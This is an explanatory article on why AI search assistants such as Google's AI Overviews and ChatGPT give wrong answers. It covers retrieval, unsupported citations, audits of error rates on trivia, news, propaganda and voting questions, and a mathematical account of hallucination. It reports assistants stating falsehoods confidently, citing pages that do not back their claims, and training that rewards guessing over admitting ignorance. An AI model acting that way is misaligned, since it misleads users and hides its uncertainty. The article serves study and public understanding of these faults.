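# Why AI search assistants give wrong answers, and why users often cannot tell

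## How does an AI search assistant produce an answer, and what counts as a wrong one?

An AI search assistant answers a query in its own prose, whereas an older search engine returns a list of pages. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, writes the answer, usually drawing on web pages that the system has just fetched. People choose to use some of these assistants, such as ChatGPT with web search or Perplexity, but Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its ordinary results, also reach people who only meant to search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024 and counted more than 2 billion users by mid-2025. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational version that takes follow-up questions. *Google's homepage is losing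 its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began replacing that button with AI controls.

People commonly blame AI search assistants' errors on hallucination, bias or poor training. Whether any of these explains a given error depends on how the assistant produced the answer, and on what counts as wrong in a paragraph of prose with links.

### From question to answer

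Google's guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". This query may not produce an AI Overview, because Google shows one only where its systems predict that a summary will add something to the ordinary results. Phrasing matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026 and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used a more ordinary sample of real users' queries and got one for about half of them.

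If the system goes ahead, it interprets the question by turning it into searches, often several at once. Google calls this query fan-out. For the lawn question, the searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The user mentioned neither herbicides nor chemicals, so the system has already guessed at what would help.

ChatGPT does something similar and can search more than once, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, ChatGPT may first turn the question into a short keyword search. After getting the results, it may run a narrower search on a single compound. It may also add the user's rough location and saved details to a search, so that a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones.

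The searches return more pages than the answer will use, so the system picks among them. Google says this choice relies on its core ranking systems, but the chosen pages often differ from the top ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages and found that, on average, both systems returned only 18% of the pages that either one returned for a query.

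Next, the system copies text from the chosen pages into the model's input, alongside the question. This whole stage, from searching to copying, is called retrieval. Outsiders cannot see how much of each page the model receives. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test in which the AI company Oumi had to assume that the model received the passage each citation pointed to, plus the page's title and address.

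The model then writes the answer a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of the question, the retrieved passages and what it has written so far. It can copy phrases from the passages, but it mostly composes new sentences. If one page recommends a weedkiller and another recommends treating lawns in spring, the answer might advise using that weedkiller in spring, which neither page does.

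Citations come last. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models identify more supporting pages while they are still generating the response. A link may therefore lead to a page that resembles the sentence rather than the page the sentence came from, though readers naturally assume it leads to the source. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open the source and check.

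### What the model has stored and what it reads

A statement in the answer can come from the model's training or from text the system has just retrieved. The model stores what it learned in training somewhere in its billions of numerical settings, without a link to a source page. Apart from the links, the answer does not show which of the two a statement came from.

Assistants differ a lot in how much they rely on stored knowledge and on web search. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 249 questions about capital cities to several systems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search never did so, and got every capital right. AI Overviews linked to about six pages per question and made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. Stored knowledge can therefore be enough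 for settled facts, but it fails on news. When the researchers entered "ricky hatton cause of death" shortly after the boxer died, the same GPT-4o setup had no recent information and wrongly reported that he was alive.

Reading web pages when the user asks a question is supposed to fix this, and often does, but only if the system searches, finds a good page and uses it properly.

### How this differs from a list of links

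A traditional results page shows titles and verbatim excerpts, each labeled with its site's name. Google ranks the results, and the user decides which to open and which to believe. If one page is false, others on the list may contradict it. An assistant does most of this comparison before the user sees anything.

An advantage of this is that an assistant can draw on pages much further down than people usually look. Few people look past the first ten results, and many stop at three. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains AI Overviews consulted were outside the ordinary top ten. But the answers are also less consistent. When the researchers repeated questions that called for yes, no or neither, the answer changed within five minutes in up to 27% of cases.

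In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Punwasi noticed the contradiction because Google still showed its older list of links, and directly beneath the overview was a link to a newspaper article about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, opens with this case.

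### True, supported, both or neither

Each statement in an answer can be tested for whether it is true and whether the page it cites supports it. A workable standard for truth is agreement with the best available evidence, which Shao (2025) uses in *New sources of inaccuracy?*. A claim that the cited pages do not support is an unsupported claim, even if it is true. Statements pass one test and fail the other more often than one might expect.

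A claim can be both true and supported by a cited source. For example, an AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' collection stated that Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, and an article it cited reported the same thing.

An answer can be true but unsupported by the source it cites. In a hypothetical case, an assistant correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but links to a page about kangaroos, so the reader can't confirm the answer from the link.

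An answer can be false but supported by the source it cites, so a reader who clicks the link finds confirmation. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place, and ranked himself first. A day later, Google was listing him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and citing his win. ChatGPT repeated the story too, according to ProPublica.

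An answer can be both *false and unsupported* by its source. In response to a question about when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, above a link to the organization's website, which lists him as an inductee.

Support also comes in degrees. Xu and colleagues sort claims under five labels: clear, vague (the page backs the claim only in broader terms), ambiguous (the cited pages conflict), incorrect (a cited page contradicts the claim) and omitted (no cited page mentions it). One AI Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, which counts as incorrect because its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The opening date of the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica is a harder case. The museum opened in 1986, but Google answered 1987 and cited a Wikipedia page that gave both years,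 which a yes-or-no test of support does not handle well.

Any error rate depends on what the researchers count as an error. Xu and colleagues measured whether claims were supported, not whether they were true. Oumi measured both, but its "correct" label covers only the fact the user asked for, while its "fully supported" label covers every claim in the summary. If a user asked for a year, an answer with the right year and two invented details would count as correct.

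### Errors that no single sentence shows

Checking an answer sentence by sentence, however carefully, will miss some of the ways it can mislead. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) notes that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses. Each response could consist entirely of true, well-cited facts about iguanas. Someone who read only one of them might still make a bad decision about buying an iguana, because of what it left out. (This kind of omission is nearly the reverse of Xu and colleagues' label, which marks something present in the answer and missing from the sources.)

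Outdated facts are hard to spot because the sentence was once true, and the cited page may still support it. The Hogan answer would have been correct a year earlier. Its wording doesn't show that it is out of date, so a reader needs either a date or some outside knowledge to notice the error.

An answer can also mislead through emphasis. Google's document warns that AI Mode, when asked to compare two things, may appear to equate them when they are not equivalent. An answer that gives a fringe theory and a well-tested one a paragraph each can describe both accurately and still leave the reader with the wrong idea of where the evidence lies, and a checker who scores individual claims would find no errors in it.

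### Three proposed causes, and a fourth

From here on, hallucination means a plausible false statement that the model produces itself rather than takes from a source. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the text the model was given. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the model's summary says they rejected it, the summary is unfaithful. Other definitions do not require the statement to be false. Oumi counts any claim that the model's input does not support. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, includes some correct statements when nothing in the training data supports them.

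The reported rate of hallucination depends on how the term is defined. Google maintains that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, meaning that they don't make things up as other chatbots might. In its test, Oumi classed a third of the Overviews' claims as hallucinated. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Oumi counts a true statement with a poor citation as a hallucination and Google does not.

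Bias is a systematic lean in which sources, facts or views an answer includes, like the error of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. A scale that is off by a random amount each day is unreliable but not biased. One answer is therefore rarely enough to establish bias. Grossman and colleagues found that about a third of AI Overviews on sensitive topics took a stance, which would amount to political bias only if the stances tended to fall on the same side. Their finding that Google's AI systems retrieve more Google-owned content than its ordinary search does comes closer to showing bias, because it describes a consistent tilt over thousands of queries.

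"Poor training" is the vaguest of the three phrases. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection, and gaps or errors in that text can carry over to the model. Shao lists biased, patchy and inconsistent training data among the sources of hallucination, along with secrecy about training, which makes faults hard to trace. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings or scores to shape how the model answers. Google, for example, says it rewards AI Mode's model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. A badly designed reward could instead encourage inaccurate or unsupported statements.

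Hallucination is a kind of output, bias is a pattern across many outputs, and poor training is a stage at which faults get in, so one error can involve all three. Suppose developers reward confident answers, and as a result the model invents birth dates it does not have, mostly for people from countries with little written about them online. It would be a mistake to blame only one of the three for those errors.

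None of them quite covers the hot-dog championship, where the assistant accurately repeated a false page. Google (2024) gave much the same explanation for an early AI Overview about how many rocks to eat. Hardly any serious pages dealt with the question, but a geology software company's site had republished a satirical article that did, and the AI Overview followed it. Google attributed most errors to misread queries, misread nuance and a shortage of good information. This is a company's account of its own product, though the rock case fits it. Shao classes a similar episode, in which an AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about computers powered by microscopic bees as fact, as a hallucination. On the narrower definition it isn't one, because the falsehood was already on the page, and a model that never invented anything would still have repeated it.

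The assistant could avoid some of these errors by declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated assistant makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to want. Overreliance is when a user accepts a wrong answer from the system.

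## How often are the answers wrong?

Published failure rates for AI search assistants range from about 5% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers tested them. Audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly found factual errors in between 5% and a little over a third of answers. The higher figures include other faults, such as poor sources or slanted wording.

### Trivia with one right answer

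The best-known accuracy figures for Google's AI Overviews come from the test that the New York Times commissioned from Oumi. The test used SimpleQA, a set of a little over 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI built for testing language models. As Webb describes the procedure, software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and converted it to text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the Overview with the known answer, while Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked each claim against the passages the Overview cited. The Overviews were right in 85% of 4,326 searches in October 2025, when they used Google's Gemini 2 model, and in 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

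Accuracy rose, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers their linked sources failed to back up also rose, from 37% in October to 56% in February. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews that Oumi could assess were both correct and supported in every claim.

Google rejects the study. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* quotes a spokesperson who said it had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, the benchmark was full of errors, and the questions did not reflect what people search for.

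The complaint about AI graders is a stronger objection to the 39% figure than to the 91% figure, because deciding whether a web page fully supports a sentence takes more judgment than matching an Overview to a known answer. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but Webb's example of those checks covers only 25 Overviews.

Google prefers its own corrected version of the benchmark, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. If that means three percentage points, the gap is small relative to a score of 91% but equals a third of the 9% error rate.

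Google's point about ordinary searches is harder to answer. OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so the set is harder than everyday trivia. But it is easier than much of what people ask, because every question has a single indisputable answer that does not change over time, which excludes questions about breaking news or what to do about a rash. The true error rate for everyday searches could be lower or higher than 9%. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own.

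TechSpot reports that in Google's internal testing, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search. If those questions were about as hard as Oumi's, searching the web removes roughly two thirds of the errors.

### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a much larger human evaluation, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion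 from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem.

The 20% figure is closer to what most people mean by the share of answers that were wrong, although they often quote the 45%. Gemini also raised the 45% figure, because it had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other three assistants exceeded 24%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

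The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding problems with sourcing, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of thirty questions could easily have produced a different overall figure.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own answers allow a rough comparison over six months. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The first round also used business or paid versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used only free versions, which may make the improvement look smaller than it was. However, the second round's organizers had to choose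 their questions further ahead, so it probably had fewer fast-moving stories, which would make the improvement look larger.

The graders also worked for organizations with a stake in the result, because assistants use those organizations' reporting and may draw away their audience. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but they depend on editors' judgment of which issues are "significant."

Newer models have done better on a narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026 and asked them to six chatbots. The best chatbots got more than 90% right when they chose from a list of answers. When they had to answer in their own words, as they do for users, their accuracy fell by 11–13%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* adds that the chatbots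 did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

### Questions built on a falsehood

Testers can also deliberately ask questions based on a false premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) is especially useful because its reporters also checked ordinary search results for the same questions.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out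 the mistake.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyze the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes answers that did only some of this, which NPR called "muddled". When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Six paragraphs in, it added that it could not find official confirmation.

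To compare AI answers with search results, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. By these measures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links. Google's summaries usually debunked the false stories, while Bing's usually did not.

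This is a good result for the chatbots, because search was judged generously. A single sound link on the first page was enough, even if few users would have opened it. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search a weaker benchmark on stories the Kremlin was promoting.

Google objected that such queries are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, but that doesn't show how it would handle a new false story.

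Chatbots may have improved at this kind of question. A year earlier, in August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The chatbots and questions differed, so the comparison is only rough.

### Questions about voting

The US midterms of November 2026 prompted several audits of AI answers about elections, where one wrong date can keep someone from voting. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The nonprofit's researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions are more ordinary than SimpleQA's.

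In a sample of answers from October, 13.9% of those about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and likely winners, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

Error rates varied widely between products. On voting questions, about a third of the answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

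Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes what the companies told NPR. Anthropic said that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared responses from that interface and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That criticism applies more to NPR's separate test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to a list of autocomplete queries.

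Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting. Claude's one-in-three error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it is wrong overall, but it is relevant to someone trying to register to vote.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, also measured the problem in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It put 2,400 prompts about ten states to six chatbot models in English and Spanish. ISD found that 12% of responses could meaningfully mislead a user. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity. ISD rated 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as accurate, specific and complete, and 84% of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other four models scored between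 61% and 66%, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The most alarming number comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that their answers on elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, so more than half of the answers must have failed on bias or sources alone. Those are real faults, but judging them depends more on the grader's view of balance.

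The audits are more consistent on which products do well than on how often answers are wrong. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports Forum AI accuracy scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. ChatGPT was well ahead of Claude in all three audits, although the researchers used different questions and standards.

### Why the figures differ

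| Audit | Answers collected | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi (Webb) | February 2026 | Trivia that had tripped older models | Wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| | | | Wrong, or any claim unsupported | 61% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | News questions from audiences | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| | | | Any significant issue | 45% |
| NPR | July 2026 | False state narratives | Anything short of a full debunk (chatbots) | About 25% |
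| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| | | | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD | Published September 2026 | Voting rules and disputed claims | Could mislead a user | 12% |
| | | | Could mislead, or left out key details | 28% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg) | Published May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
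| | | | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Within a single audit, a broad definition gives at least twice the rate of a narrow one, and in Oumi's audit almost seven times the rate. Switching from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 had a smaller effect, cutting the error rate under Oumi's narrow definition from 15% to 9%.

Error rates also depend on how hard the questions are, as the earthquake and World Cup questions showed. An audience's everyday questions produce different results from questions that testers choose because models are likely to get them wrong. But assistants can also fail on questions that are easy for ordinary search. The Tow Center's older test used news excerpts that Google could readily trace to their source, yet The Next Web reports that ChatGPT Search was completely wrong on 57% of the 200 queries.

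Auditors also choose whether people or machines grade the answers. A single answer could take the EBU's journalists hours to check, which limits how many answers a human audit can cover. Machines can grade thousands, but they add mistakes. Studies can differ widely even on the same product and type of fault. Oumi's model judged a third of the claims in AI Overviews unsupported, while Xu and colleagues put the figure at about one in nine. The two studies used different queries as well as different graders, so the graders may not explain all of the difference.

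Free and paid versions may run different models, and a developer interface may lack features of the public website, so a result for one version may not apply to another. The BBC's two rounds are of little use for comparing versions because the questions also changed.

Error rates also depend on how often an assistant declines to answer. The EBU left refusals out of its percentages, but this made little difference because assistants refused only 0.5% of its questions. In NewsGuard's tests, however, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. A chatbot that declines its hardest questions will repeat fewer falsehoods but help fewer people. Innovating for the Public Good found a similar trade-off between languages, with 32% of its Spanish voting questions getting a refusal, an error message or no answer, against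 14% of the same questions in English.

When an audit asks each question only once, its results depend partly on luck, since answers to the same question can change within minutes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some changed materially from one day to another. A one-off audit with 30 questions could therefore make a chatbot look more or less accurate than it usually is.

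Most of these audits also lack a baseline. The EBU's journalists did not measure how often someone using ordinary search would have come away with the wrong death toll for the earthquake. Their 20% figure shows that assistants make many errors, but not whether people were better informed before assistants were available. NPR's comparison addresses this, but only for propaganda.

### From a percentage to wrong answers per day

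News reports often use Oumi's 9% to estimate the number of wrong answers. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, starts with Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. If half of them show an AI Overview, that makes 6.85 billion Overviews a day. If 9% of those are wrong, Google gives about 616 million wrong answers a day. That is an average of roughly nine per month for each of the feature's 2 billion monthly users.

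The share of searches that show an Overview is less certain than the number of searches. The assumed share of one half matches what Grossman and colleagues found for real users' queries, but Xu and colleagues got an Overview for fewer than one in ten trending queries that were not phrased as questions. If the true share were 10%, the daily total of wrong answers would drop to about 123 million. TechSpot effectively assumes that every search produces an Overview and that a tenth of Overviews are wrong, which gives a far higher figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour, or nearly 1.4 billion a day.

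The weakest step in Chandler's estimate is applying the 9% error rate to all Google searches. Oumi measured that rate on trivia questions that other models had already failed to answer correctly, and many searches are not like that. Someone who types a shop's name, for example, may only want its website. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 3%, a figure chosen for illustration, Chandler's total would fall to about 205 million. If instead every Overview with an unsupported claim counted as wrong, the total would rise above 4 billion, based on Oumi's figures.

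Even at the low estimates, with Overviews on 10% of searches and errors in 3% of Overviews, Google would give about 41 million wrong answers a day.

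## Why does a language model state things that are false?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A misleading web page might explain one wrong date, but it is unlikely to explain three different ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a mathematical account of where such answers come from. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The researchers argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training can remove many of these statements, but developers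 mostly judge models by tests that reward guessing.

### Judging statements and writing them

In pretraining, a model learns to give each possible text a probability that matches how often such text occurs, whether or not it is true. The model easily learns that a date is likely to follow the words "Adam Kalai was born on", but it cannot learn which date is right unless the training text contains it.

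Kalai and colleagues connect this to the task of labeling statements as valid or wrong, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements, which the researchers assume are all valid, come from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. For instance, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, while "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error.

A language model needs no extra training for this test because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. This cutoff is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often. One person's birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364.

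The main result links the model's score on this test to the errors in its own writing:

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the error rate, meaning the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- mis is the misclassification rate, the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is small when there are few ways to be right and many to be wrong.
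- δ (delta) is the calibration term. It looks only at texts above the cutoff, and measures the gap between how often the model generates them and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because half of the test consists of valid statements. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

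The model can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30% of real text, which is 15% of the test. If δ is zero, texts below the cutoff also make up 30% of what the model generates. Valid texts can account for only a little of that 30%, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The subtracted ratio |V|/|E| is the most that valid texts can account for.

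The bound can be very close to the real error rate, as it is for a birthday that the training text never mentions. A model that must name a date can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the cutoff, so the model rejects every date. It wrongly rejects the true date, so it fails half of the test. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

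Spelling is at the other extreme. The training text repeatedly shows the difference between "Greetings" and "Greatings", so the model rarely misjudges them and the bound is close to zero. The same training can therefore produce a model that almost never misspells a word but invents dates.

### Facts that appear only once

A method that Alan Turing devised can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text, even though nobody can list them. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species have yet to appear.

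Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthday never appears. The model can only guess at those, and it will almost always be wrong. A base model, which has been through pretraining only, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

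The theorem's exact minimum error rate is the share of once-only statements minus 2/364, the calibration error δ and an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a 20% share, 100 million examples and no calibration error, the minimum is about 18%. With one million examples, it is less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would barely exceed 20%, so the estimate of about 20% is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

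The best model in the proof memorizes every birthday it has seen, even those it has seen only once, and makes mistakes only on birthdays it has never seen. The proof uses the birthdays that appear once to measure how much the model has not seen.

Rarity matters because a model can't infer a person's birthday from their name and has to learn it from the training text. Country capitals are nearly as arbitrary, but the training text repeats them constantly, which is consistent with GPT-4o's perfect score on capitals without searching.

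A language model can state false things even when its training text contains no errors, because the text leaves some facts out. Deleting every false page would not supply a birthday that no page gives. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not solve the problem either. A model that imitates writers will say it about as often as they do, but writers say it when they lack a fact, which is not necessarily when the model lacks it. False pages add to the problem because the model can repeat their errors.

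In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the single-occurrence argument with simulations. Hallucination rose from near zero, roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. This supports the mathematical argument, although the simulations used controlled data, which is much tidier than the web.

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid test because of how it processes text, even when it isn't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. The question only requires counting letters, but language models process text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

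### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is useless. It satisfies the inequality because it always produces a phrase that real text rarely contains. This makes its δ close to 1, and subtracting that δ leaves a bound of about zero.

A model that only repeats passages from error-free training text also avoids false statements. In the birthday example, it never generates the unseen statements that make up 20% of real ones, so its δ is about 20%, which cancels the bound. But it cannot write a new sentence, so it cannot summarize a page or answer a question that its training text doesn't already answer.

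A more useful way to avoid false statements is to answer the questions one can and abstain from the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program with a calculator and a database of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", that says "I don't know" to everything else. It predicts text poorly, because real text is full of facts outside its database, but few users would mind. The bound is therefore consistent with an AI assistant that never hallucinates, but such an assistant has to stop imitating ordinary text where its knowledge runs out.

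Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would make the model a better predictor. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The *Nature* article concludes that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, with its stated confidence matching its accuracy.

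In the simulations by Miao and Kearns, repeating about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases, while making calibration worse. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting depends on how often a model produces statements absent from its training text. A model that does so often will very probably hallucinate, however badly calibrated it is.

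Some researchers make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* presents a proof of this by Xu and colleagues (2024). For any computable model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers, at least one of which the model must get wrong. It counts every output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, usually including "I don't know", so it doesn't contradict Kalai's example of the calculator and database. The proof also gives no reason to expect errors on birthdays in particular, and no estimate of how common errors are.

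### Objections and a rival explanation

The single-occurrence argument assumes that nothing can be inferred about facts missing from the training text. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for much of science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under the assumptions in Kalai and Vempala's version, it would be practically impossible for a model to discover anything, because a discovery is a true statement that the training text lacks.

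Some researchers propose that some statements absent from a model's training data are plausible, while most are arbitrary falsehoods. If each plausible statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that makes such statements should produce, on average, one false statement for every new true one. If the chance is 90%, it should produce one false statement for every nine new true ones.

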